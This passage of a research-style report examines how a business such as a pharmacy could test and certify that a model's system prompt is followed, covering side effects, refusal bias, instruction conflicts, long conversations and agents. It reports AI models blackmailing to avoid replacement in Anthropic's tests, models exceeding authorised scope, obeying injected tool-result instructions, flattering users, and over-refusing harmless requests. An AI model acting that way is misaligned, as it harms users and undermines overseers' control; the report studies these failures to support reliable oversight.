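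If the pharmacy can't deduce the last term by logic alone, it has to estimate that term by scoring answers on the new objective. Those scores would bound R₂ directly, usually more tightly than the inequality does. The inequality fails if the pharmacy adds the new rule to the prompt, because the assistant will then give different answers and R₁ may change.

Declaring a set of objectives in advance allows a guarantee that also covers weighted averages of them. If a fixed prompt has a certified average loss of at most 1% on each of five objectives, every weighted average of the five losses is also at most 1%, so the pharmacy can decide later how much each objective matters. To certify all five at once with 95% confidence, it would need to test 459 questions and have every answer pass on all five objectives. The five 1% limits would still allow up to a 5% chance that an answer fails on at least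 one objective.

This shortcut works only if the system stays the same when the weights change. The models in *Which Preferences to Train On?* and *Meta-Aligner* change their behaviour with the weights, so a test at one setting doesn't cover another. A deployer of such a model could certify a few settings and offer only those.

The pharmacy needs a fresh test for a rule about brands, because the rule doesn't follow from any earlier rule or belong to a declared family. Adding the rule changes the prompt, so the test has to cover doses again too. If the pharmacy scored 368 new questions on both rules and found no failures, it could certify a failure rate of at most 1% on each rule, with 95% confidence that both bounds hold. With 20 rules it would need 597 questions, the same number as for 20 candidate prompts, but somebody would have to check every answer against all 20 rules.

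## What else changes when a prompt pushes one objective?

A sentence the pharmacy adds to its prompt for one purpose can change the answers in other ways. An assistant with a strict rule about doses might also refuse to explain how to store insulin, or answer every question in stiff legal language. A side effect is a change in a property that the pharmacy didn't ask to change. The pharmacy won't see it in the failure rate on doses, which measures only one property.

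### Measuring the unrequested change

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) studies side effects in rewriting tasks. It treats each text as a point with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each measured property. The source text is at s, the user wants a text at g, and the model's rewrite is at y. The steering error is the distance between the rewrite and the goal, ‖g − y‖.

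This error has two parts. Let a be the length of the part that runs along the requested change, from s towards g, and b the length of the part perpendicular to it. Then

miscalibration = a / ‖g − s‖

orthogonality = b / ‖y − s‖

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or undershot the request, relative to the size of the request. Orthogonality measures how much of the model's movement was in directions the user didn't ask for.

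Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4. The user asks to raise the difficulty to 0.7 and doesn't mention formality, so the goal is (0.7, 0.4). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.8). This is 0.1 too low on difficulty and 0.4 too high on formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41. The requested change was 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The text moved 0.3 in difficulty and 0.4 in formality, a distance of 0.5, so the orthogonality is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

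Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and the actual change. At 0.71, the text changes as much in unrequested directions as in the requested one. A model that returns the text unchanged gets a perfect orthogonality of 0 but a miscalibration of 1, so neither number is very informative without the other.

### Results on rewriting

Chang and colleagues chose four properties that a program can score by fixed rules: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The formality rule compares the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. The reading difficulty scale runs from 0 (US school grade 2.8) to 1 (grade 12.9).

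The main test paired 64 source texts with 32 goals each, giving 2,048 rewriting tasks. The texts were news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and plot summaries. Each goal changed three of the four properties and left the fourth alone. A template turned the goal into a request such as "make it slightly longer and much more formal". The standard prompt also included an instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward.

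The models were four versions of GPT from 3.5 to 4.1, o1-mini, o3-mini, Llama 3 to 3.3, two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and three Qwen3 models. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so these results may not hold for current models.

Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the level of each property at random. That error would equal about four and a half school grades if it were all in reading difficulty. Larger models were better at changing a property by the right amount. In the Llama 3.1 family, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 with 8 billion parameters to 0.455 with 70 billion. Orthogonality barely improved with size, and Llama 3.3 70B had the best median, 0.718.

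That figure overstates how much the unnamed properties changed, because orthogonality also counts an uneven response to the request. If a user asks for equal increases in difficulty and length, and the model makes the right change to difficulty but none to length, orthogonality is 0.71 even though every unnamed property stayed the same. Since each goal named three properties, the median mixes such uneven changes with changes to the fourth property. Requests that named reading difficulty but not formality give clearer evidence. When asked for a harder text, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal as well.

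Chang and colleagues then tried other prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, some with an instruction to plan the edits first and others with a list of specific edits, such as combining short sentences. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when they added such a list and removed the instruction to change nothing else. That instruction seems to have made the model too cautious about the changes the user wanted, while reducing side effects only a little. Orthogonality stayed high under every prompt.

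Best-of-n selection worked better. A program drew several rewrites from the same small model and kept the one with the lowest steering error. With four draws, the median error was 0.404, lower than that of any model with a single draw, including GPT-4.1 at 0.429. But each doubling of the number of draws, up to 128, reduced the error by at most 0.031. The model can therefore produce rewrites with smaller side effects, but it rarely does. Selection also can't protect a property unless the program has a score for it.

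Finally, Chang and colleagues changed the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning. They used a simpler task with only two properties, difficulty and formality, and each request named one of them. In this task, orthogonality does measure movement in the unnamed property. The table gives averages over 1,024 tasks with texts not used in training.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
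|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one draw | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Original, best of 128 draws | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The original model's orthogonality was low partly because the model changed very little. It copied the source text unchanged in 13% of tasks, and its miscalibration was close to 1, the score for an unchanged copy. Training on the whole error made the model carry out requests much more accurately and left orthogonality about the same. When the training rewarded only the requested change, orthogonality more than doubled.

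Side effects can survive training. When asked to make one news story much more informal, the trained model did so by adding filler phrases. These lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33 and raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6.

### Are some side effects unavoidable?

Harder texts are usually more formal, and perhaps no writer could change one of these properties without the other. If so, the errors attributed to models under this framework would instead reflect a fact about language. Consistent with this, Llama 3.3 70B had a higher median steering error when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in opposite directions (0.535) than when the user wanted them to move together (0.404).

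Chang and colleagues reply that the two scores depend on different features of a text. The reading level is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

and parts of speech, which determine formality, don't appear in it. A writer can therefore compensate for one change with another. In one of their examples, the user wanted a Reddit post to be more formal but easier to read. The post had 22.5 words per sentence and 1.1 syllables per word, which puts it at about grade 6. The original Llama 3.1 8B used longer words, with 1.7 syllables on average, and the text rose to about grade 13. The trained model also used longer words, with 1.4 syllables, but cut its sentences to 12.5 words, and the text stayed just below grade 6. They picked this example because the improvement was unusually large, so it proves that such a rewrite is possible without showing that it is typical.

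Chang and colleagues also looked at correlations between properties in the rewrites after removing the variation that the source text and the request could explain. Many pairs of properties that were positively correlated in the source texts were negatively correlated in what remained. If the rewrites had only followed the usual patterns of written English, the signs should have stayed the same, so the model itself seems to add some of the correlation. They call this analysis preliminary, and it covers only Llama 3.1 8B.

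This reply refutes the claim that all the side effects are unavoidable, but it doesn't show how many could be avoided, because nobody measured how well the best possible rewrite would do for each goal. The framework assumes that every goal is achievable, but some goals may not be achievable for some texts.

Changing one broad trait may also change another. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, is entangled with warmth under activation steering, and that new steering methods could mostly separate the two. But someone working only with prompts can't use those methods.

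Other side effects are logical consequences of the objective. If the pharmacy forbids its assistant to name any quantity of a medicine, the assistant can't tell a worried customer the maximum daily dose. The pharmacy could fix this only by choosing a narrower rule, not by rewording the same one.

### Prompts compared with other methods

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of 23 methods, including two kinds of prompt, for making a model work a given concept into its answers. They tested the methods on the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using up to 500 concepts. Eleven other measures covered areas including relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, following instructions, social bias and the handling of harmful requests. The composite side effect is the average deterioration across these measures, with each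 deterioration expressed as a share of the measure's range.

One prompt was a short instruction that another language model had tailored to the concept. Every activation-steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than this prompt also had a larger composite side effect. For example, the token-by-token method from *Steer Like the LLM* raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30 points out of 2, but worsened the other measures by an average of 12% of their ranges.

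The comparison depends on how much weight each measure gets, so Yang, Jiang and colleagues repeated it with a million random sets of weights. In over 99% of them, still no method beat the tailored prompt on both concept expression and side effects. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few measures, the share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. A deployer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore do better with another method.

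The second prompt used the same sentence for every concept, ordering the model to include related content even if the answer made no sense. The table compares the two prompts on 50 concepts. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 2, and each figure is the change from the model's score without a prompt.

| Model and prompt | Concept expression gained | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
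|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tailored | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, blunt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tailored | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B, blunt | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Both prompts allowed some loss of relevance by permitting off-topic content, but the wording made a large difference. On the smaller model, the blunt prompt did worse on every measure. On the larger one, its outputs expressed the concepts more strongly but lost about 13 times as much relevance as the other prompt's.

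The other languages were Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the tailored prompt, the concepts came through about as strongly as in English or more so, but relevance fell roughly twice as much. A pharmacy that checks its prompt for side effects only in English could therefore underestimate them for customers who write in Spanish, even if the rule about doses works equally well in both languages.

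### Safer and less useful

Safety instructions can have an obvious side effect, which is that the model also refuses harmless requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use signal detection theory to separate two reasons why a model might refuse more unsafe requests. It may have become better at recognising them, or it may have become readier to refuse anything. Let H be the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and F the share of safe ones it refuses. Then

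d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into the matching position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes safe from unsafe requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

One study tested eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models, each setting a priority such as refusing, answering directly or asking for clarification. The average c was 0.302 for prompts that emphasised refusal and 0.553 for prompts that emphasised answering, and it was lower for the refusal prompts in all 13 models. Differences in d′ were smaller and less consistent. Its average was 2.46 for prompts that emphasised answering, 2.28 for those that asked for clarification and 2.25 for those that required evidence, and most other pairs of prompts didn't differ significantly. Stating a rule more explicitly also made models more likely to refuse, but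 didn't reliably improve d′.

Suppose the pharmacy switches to a prompt that lowers c from 0.553 to 0.302 while d′ stays at 2.3. The assistant's refusal rate then rises from 72% to 80% for unsafe requests and from 4.4% to 7.3% for safe ones. If 100 of the pharmacy's 10,000 daily requests are unsafe, the assistant refuses about eight more unsafe requests a day and nearly 290 more safe ones.

The choice of model affected d′ far more than the prompt did. After allowing for the other factors, the model explained 91% of the remaining variation in d′ and the kind of prompt explained 8%. A pharmacy whose assistant confuses safe and unsafe questions may therefore gain more from switching models than from rewriting the rule. There is less evidence for the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for each open-weight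 model.

The analysis also classifies every answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If a customer asks something dangerous and the assistant offers a safe alternative, that counts as a failure to refuse. Prompts that encourage safe help may therefore look worse by d′ than they are.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) provides some evidence that a safety prompt needn't make a model less useful. Its psychology-informed system prompt asks for refusals that include elements such as empathy and referrals to outside help. With Qwen3.5-27B, this prompt improved the quality of refusals by 28.1% over a generic prompt and preserved performance on tasks that called for no refusal. But this gain concerns how the model refuses and doesn't show whether it refuses the right requests.

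### Properties the prompt never mentions

Chang and colleagues could detect the unrequested change in formality because they already had a formula for measuring formality. If the rewrites had also left out important facts, the steering error would not have shown it. Even when a property is scored, a test can miss a change in it if the questions rarely bring up the relevant behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which measures how steering one behaviour changes each of several others, makes this point about its own tests. For example, the pharmacy could check thousands of answers about doses for advice to stop a prescribed medicine and find none, because few of those customers were thinking of stopping.

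A prompt can also trigger a behaviour that has no apparent connection with its wording. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows this in models fine-tuned to link pairs of behaviours. System prompts that asked for one behaviour in a pair, without mentioning the other, produced the other in 56%, 47% and 45% of answers for the three pairs tested. Every phrasing had this effect, though its size varied. The links were created deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are in ordinary models. But a pharmacy that rents a model has no list of the links that the model's training may have created.

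Automated searches can find some side effects that nobody thought to look for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) tests a program that proposes ways a model's behaviour may have changed and keeps those that pass a validation step. When a model had been trained to forget certain material, the program found almost no changes using questions about values and personality, but found some using factual sentences for the model to complete. These tests involved changes to a model's weights, but the pharmacy could compare answers under two prompts in a similar way, though the results would again depend on the questions used.

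There is one bound that covers every property at once, including those nobody has named. Let D be the average total variation distance between the assistant's answers under the old and new prompts. For any yes-or-no property of an answer,

|R_new − R_old| ≤ D

where R_old and R_new are the failure rates under the two prompts. If the new sentence about brands changed only the answers to questions about brands, and those were 5% of all questions, no failure rate could rise by more than 5 percentage points.

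An instruction can slightly change the probabilities of every later token, whatever the question. If K is the average KL divergence between the two sets of answers, D is at most √(K/2). A divergence of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over a 200-token answer, which raises the limit on D to 1, so the bound rules out nothing. To guarantee a change of at most 5 percentage points with this bound, the pharmacy would need a divergence of no more than 0.000025 nats per token, and an instruction with so little effect would hardly be worth adding. After a substantial edit, the pharmacy's old results therefore give no useful bound, even for properties that neither version of the prompt mentions.

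## How reliably do current models keep to standing instructions?

An assistant may follow the same prompt almost every time in one situation and rarely in another. If the pharmacy tests only short, polite questions, it will learn little about what happens when customers ask for exactly what the prompt forbids or keep a conversation going for an hour. Researchers have measured how well models follow instructions under these harder conditions, mostly using instructions about form, such as length or language, because a program can check those without a judge. Scores from 2024 and 2025 are often out of date, though the newer results are mixed.

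### When the user asks for the opposite

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, built 1,200 tests from 100 writing tasks and six pairs of contradictory instructions. For example, the system prompt demands at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. They also ran each pair with the instructions swapped, so each instruction appeared in the system prompt half the time. The table shows how often six models from 2024 followed the instruction that was meant to take priority.

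| Model | One instruction, no conflict | System prompt against user | Same conflict, with labels and a priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 10% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 14% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 20% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 43% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 47% | 71% |

For the last column, Geng and colleagues labelled the two instructions "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stated in the system prompt which had priority. This helped a lot, but stating the priority in the user's message helped even more, so the system prompt's special status contributed little. The pharmacy couldn't use this method because it can't label what its customers write.

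All six models also favoured lower-case text over capitals, and more than ten sentences over fewer than five, regardless of which message asked for them. They would therefore have appeared reliable at following a system prompt that asked for lower case. Similarly, an assistant that avoids recommending doses may be following its training rather than the pharmacy's instruction.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 41 conflicts between instructions about language, formatting, style and content. Every model followed the instructions over 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the user contradicted the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. To separate the effect of placement from that of the instruction itself, the researchers then put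 both instructions in the user's message and compared how often the models followed the same instruction.

| Model | Effect of moving the instruction into the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 points |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 points |
| Two Llama models | −26 and −29 points |

When instructions conflicted, the Llama models were less likely to follow one if it came from the system prompt. This effect was close to zero in Gemma 3, possibly because its chat format has no separate place for a system prompt and adds it to the user's message. When the user's message was worded as an attempt to bypass the rules, the two Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time. The three models at the top of the table showed no comparable drop.

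The losing instruction still affected the network's activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier that read the activations just before the answer began predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier that was given only the type of conflict and its wording. Balp-Straffon and colleagues raised the system prompt's success rate on four conflicts from 13% to 53% by adding a suitable direction to the activations, which someone who can only write prompts can't do.

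Models often fail to follow a system prompt even when the user doesn't contradict it. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used system prompts that confined an assistant to one field, such as medicine, and told it to refuse everything else. Five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters refused only 18% to 66% of ordinary off-topic questions and 1% to 45% of adversarially generated ones. The questions were harmless, and the models had been trained to answer such questions. The pharmacy's rule about doses is similar, because it tells the assistant to withhold information that it could easily give.

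Dong and colleagues could strengthen the prompt's effect by running the model twice, once with the custom system prompt and once with a default one. If z is a token's score under the custom prompt and z₀ its score under the default, the software samples from

z + α · (z − z₀)

where α is a chosen strength, not a risk level. A token that scores 2 with the custom prompt and 1 with the default gets a score of 3 at a strength of 1. With Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of ordinary off-topic questions rose from 18% to 61% at a strength of 1 and to 81% at a strength of 2. But the share of legitimate questions that it accepted fell from 99% to 73% and then 44%. The paper describes acceptance as stable or rising, yet its own results table shows a fall for all five models. As with the safety prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, much of the gain came from refusing more of everything. The method also changes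 token scores, so it goes beyond prompting.

### Many rules at once

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the words when given all 500. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, reran the test with newer models and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize made the list longer. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words on a list of 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half on a list of 2,000.

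The rerun was published in a blog post and used a modest number of runs, and including a word is an easy instruction to follow. The scoring is also lenient, since a report that omits 50 of 5,000 required words still scores 99%, whereas a pharmacy with 20 rules wants every answer to obey all 20.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on combinations of up to 12 requirements. These came from 36 types, such as avoiding a letter, writing exactly three paragraphs or keeping every word under a certain length. An answer counted as a success only if it met every requirement. A program rejected impossible combinations and checked the answers. The table gives results for five of the models, averaged over all the tests that could be passed.

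| Model | Single requirements met | Answers that met all of them | Number of requirements at which success fell below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 64% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 50% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 39% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 32% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46% | 12% | 2 |

For 12 of the 15 models, success fell below 50% at three requirements or fewer. The scoring method may partly explain some of the lower scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked its final answer with the requested tags in only 47% of cases. In the rest, the program scored its whole output, including any working. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 now have successors.

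Vasileva found that failures on different requirements were almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.07. The chance of meeting every requirement is therefore roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one. If the pharmacy's assistant obeyed each of 20 rules in 99% of answers, it would obey all 20 in about 82% of answers. To obey all 20 in 95% of answers, it would need to obey each rule in 99.7%.

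This calculation has to use one model's rates. When there were eight requirements, the 15 models met each one 41% of the time on average, which would suggest that only 0.08% of answers met all eight. The measured figure was 5.7%, partly because the average combines strong models, which often succeed, and weak ones, which almost never do.

Models follow prompts less reliably as the number of rules grows, and prompts in real use contain enough rules for this to matter. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found an average of 5.1 checkable rules per prompt in system prompts from two public platforms. They also added up to 20 rules of the form "if this happens, write that" to the prompt of a text adventure game. Although the users in this test didn't argue with the rules, the pass rates of GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and two other models approached zero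 as the number of rules increased. Those models are now old, so the exact curve is of historical interest.

Rearranging the rules seems to help little. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test by Eliav in which five models received 10 to 160 rules in various formats, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Once there were 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one, regardless of format or placement. In Vasileva's experiments, asking the model to plan first did not change the number of requirements at which compliance collapsed. Having it correct its own answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised that number by one or two.

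The type of rule matters too. With each added requirement, those about structure, such as an exact number of paragraphs, lost twice as much of their initial success rate as those about individual words. Simple yes-or-no decisions were hardly affected. Kutomanov also describes experiments by Mittal, who gave models a second task to do while they followed instructions about form. Compliance with requirements about the end of the answer fell by up to 50%, but compliance with prohibitions hardly changed. This is encouraging for a pharmacy whose main rule is a prohibition, but the prohibitions in these tests concerned things a program can detect, and an indirect recommendation of a dose is harder to recognise.

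An LLM judge can make models look more reliable at following instructions than they are. In an experiment by Harada and colleagues that Kutomanov summarises, models received ten instructions at once. According to a judge model, 65.7% of answers followed all ten, but according to a program, only 21.3% did. A certificate based on the judge's verdicts would have badly overstated how often the models complied.

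### Long conversations

*SEQUOR* (2026) tests how well models follow constraints, taken from real data, over 50-turn conversations. In one setting, most of the models were below 60% accuracy by the last turn. According to Kutomanov, accuracy fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last with a single constraint, and by more than 38% with several. When users introduced the constraints one after another, it fell by more than 40%. Replacing a constraint halfway through restored the original accuracy, but it then declined faster. An LLM judge scored the answers, so the downward trend is probably more reliable than the absolute accuracy figures.

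In the benchmark, every constraint in force at a given turn was stated at most 15 turns earlier, so the models weren't failing simply because the text had dropped out of their context. A system prompt is at a disadvantage in this respect because it appears only once, at the beginning.

Many tests add constraints as the conversation goes on, which makes the effect of length look larger than it is. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% accuracy on the first turn to 40% on the tenth, and Qwen3-8B from 72% to 6%. It links the fall to the growing number of constraints, since the model can break any one of them. For a pharmacy whose rules stay the same throughout, SEQUOR's result for a single constraint is a better guide to the effect of length.

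Models can also become less reliable when customers reveal what they need bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split 31 complete requests into two to eight pieces each, which a simulated user supplied over several turns. With just two pieces, both models tested did slightly worse in their better attempts, and their results varied much more from one attempt to the next. The paper measured performance on the user's task, not adherence to standing instructions. But a customer might ask about a painkiller first and mention a pregnancy two messages later, and a test made of single messages would never include that.

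Earlier turns can also make a model less likely to follow its instructions. Mu and colleagues filled the context with 5, 10 or 20 examples of unrelated tasks, such as translation, and checked whether the model still followed its system prompt. Examples spread over separate turns, with the assistant's replies in between, were generally more distracting than the same examples in one message, and adding more of them increased the distraction. This fits the account by Bigelow and colleagues, in which each example is evidence about how the model should behave.

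Repeating standing instructions is an easy way for operators to improve obedience. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov describes, models had to follow up to six formatting rules over 20 turns. Obedience averaged 81% on the first turn and 64% on the last, and repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised obedience by 22 points on average. Mittal's more recent experiments also found that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored obedience to between 90% and 100%, which still leaves up to one failure in ten.

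### Small changes of wording

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether models that follow an instruction in one wording also follow it in others. It took tasks from IFEval, the set of checkable instructions on which prompting beat activation steering, and used ten variants of each. Some rephrased the request, some added a distracting instruction, and others altered the details of the task. A model passed a task only if it succeeded on all ten variants. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original tasks and 78.4% under this stricter rule. The best open-weight model fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and several others lost more than half their original score.

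If GPT-5 had failed each variant independently 4.1% of the time, it would have passed all ten in about 66% of cases. It actually did so in 78.4%, which suggests that its failures were concentrated on certain tasks, where changing the wording could decide the outcome. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, so these figures don't show how much wording affects the models in use now.

Varied wording is not a problem for a certificate based on a random sample of customers' messages, because the sample includes it in the right proportions. But a pharmacist who writes 300 test questions about doses will tend to reuse a few phrases, and the assistant might do well on those and badly on questions worded differently, such as those from a worried parent.

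An operator's wording can have unintended effects. In July 2025, xAI deleted a line about politically incorrect claims from Grok's prompt, which suggests that the company thought the line had contributed to Grok's hate speech. The line contained no instruction to express hatred of anyone, and it set a condition that hate speech doesn't meet. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI later also removed lines that gave Grok a dry sense of humour and allowed vulgarity. The edits don't prove which line caused which behaviour, since other things may have changed at the same time.

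Prompt edits can also fix problems quickly. When GPT-4o became too flattering in 2025, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. But Neumann and colleagues note that developers rarely report systematic tests of what their system prompts do, and seem to write and change them ad hoc. The Grok case shows that, without such tests, problems with an edit may appear only once the public uses the model.

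### Assistants that can act

Agents are models that work through tools such as email or a code editor. They can break a rule by doing something that can't be undone, whereas a filter may still catch a chatbot's bad answer. Agents' instructions also tend to be longer. In *AGENTIF* (2025), instructions collected from real agent applications averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. Models generally performed worse as the instructions got longer or included more constraints. Even the best model tested at the time followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely.

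In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested models as email agents in fictional companies. In some scenarios, the agent learned that it was about to be replaced and came across private information it could use for blackmail. Anthropic then added explicit prohibitions to the system prompt, including one against using personal information to coerce people. Harmful acts became less frequent but didn't stop.

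Anthropic designed these scenarios to put the agent under pressure, so the rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary office work. The result is important because the agent sometimes broke a clear and relevant prohibition without being asked to. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, the model followed a user whose request conflicted with the system prompt. In Anthropic's scenarios, the situation alone was enough, and a pharmacy would find that much harder to anticipate than a customer's demand.

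Later models have also gone beyond their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model built for long tasks had posted publicly to GitHub, a code-sharing site, against its instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

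Such cases prove that a failure can happen but don't show how often it does. Even so, OpenAI decided against releasing this model, although it can change its models' weights as well as their prompts, while a pharmacy that rents a model can change only the prompt.

Small failure rates add up over an agent's many actions, as they do over many customers' questions. The operator can restrict the agent's tools instead of relying on the prompt. If the pharmacy's assistant has no tool for placing orders, no message can make it place one, just as no message can get a forbidden string past an exact filter. But an agent needs some tools to be useful, and how it uses them still depends on the model.

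### What training has improved

There is good evidence that developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority. The GPT-4o models in Geng and colleagues' study, which had received such training, rarely pointed out that their instructions conflicted. When they did, they followed the user's instruction in under 1% of cases, compared with 38% for Llama 3.1 70B. Within the Gemma 4 family, the system prompt's effect increased with model size, from none in the smallest model to 45 points in the largest.

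Mu and colleagues did this kind of training. They had a model write about ten user messages for each of 1,850 real system prompts, half in line with the prompt's rules and half in conflict with them. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on good answers, together with other chat data, and afterwards on pairs of good and bad answers. The trained model followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on every benchmark they used, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini on the hierarchy of instructions.

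They also tested the model as an agent on tasks in which text fetched by its tools contained malicious instructions. The original model followed those instructions in 4.2% of trials, and the fully trained model in none. The fully trained model completed the user's own task in 28% of trials, up from 25%. The published percentages correspond to 330 trials, so even if the trials were independent, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the fully trained model's failure rate would be 0.9%. The tasks were also the easiest in the benchmark.

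The gains don't always extend to new kinds of conflict. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on four of their six types of conflict and tested it on the other two. It improved on some types but not others, even though the writing tasks were the same as in training. Mu and colleagues used far more varied data and saw broader gains, which suggests that variety helps. Neither study can show that a model trained this way will give priority to a rule about doses.

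For the pharmacy, better training mainly reduces the failure rate that it can hope to certify. Suppose 2% of customers press the assistant for a dose after it has referred them to the pharmacist, and it never gives one otherwise. If the system prompt wins 10% of these conflicts, as in the weakest model tested by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the overall failure rate is 1.8%. If it wins 96%, as in the strongest, the rate is 0.08%, well within a limit of 1%. (Both figures come from conflicts about form, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether safety rules behave the same way.)

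The better model still fails in one conflict out of 25. If a shortage or a rumour led 30% of customers to press for a dose, its overall failure rate would rise to 1.2%, above the limit, even with the same model and prompt. A customer who can keep asking has a better than one in 25 chance of succeeding, and wherever the finite-guardrail theorem of Wolf and colleagues applies, enough text will overcome the prompt. The pharmacy would also have to measure the improvement again after every model update.

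## How would a practitioner verify that an objective is met?

Suppose a pharmacy wants to promise that its assistant won't recommend doses under a new system prompt. Before it sees any results, it should decide what counts as a failure, which conversations the promise covers, how many to score and who will score them. If it can still change the rule or the sample afterwards, it can usually find a version that the assistant passes.

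### A rule that people can score

"Never recommend a dose" leaves too much to the scorer's judgment. The pharmacy rewrites it so that a reply fails if a customer could work out from it how much of a medicine to take, or how often, and then decides how to score borderline cases.

| The assistant's reply | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Adults usually take two tablets, but ask the pharmacist" | Fails | The referral doesn't remove the dose |
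| Agrees that the amount a customer has suggested sounds right | Fails | It confirms a dose without naming a number |
| Reads out the dose printed on the packet | Fails | The customer learns how much to take |
| "Follow the instructions on the packet" | Passes | It gives no amount |
| "We sell it in boxes of 24 tablets" | Passes | The number isn't a dose |
| Gives an amount for a dog | Fails | The rule covers every patient |

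Two pharmacists apply the draft to the same 50 old replies without consulting each other, and clarify the wording wherever they disagree.

An assistant that answered every question with "ask the pharmacist" would never break this rule. The pharmacy therefore adds a second objective. When a customer asks about something other than a dose, the reply should answer the question at least 95% of the time.

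### The conversations covered

The promise will cover conversations that customers start in English on the pharmacy's website. The pharmacy excludes people who deliberately try to make the assistant break the rule, because it cannot randomly sample their attempts. Each conversation counts as one trial, which fails if any reply in it fails. The pharmacy sets the risk level at 1% and the failure level at 5%.

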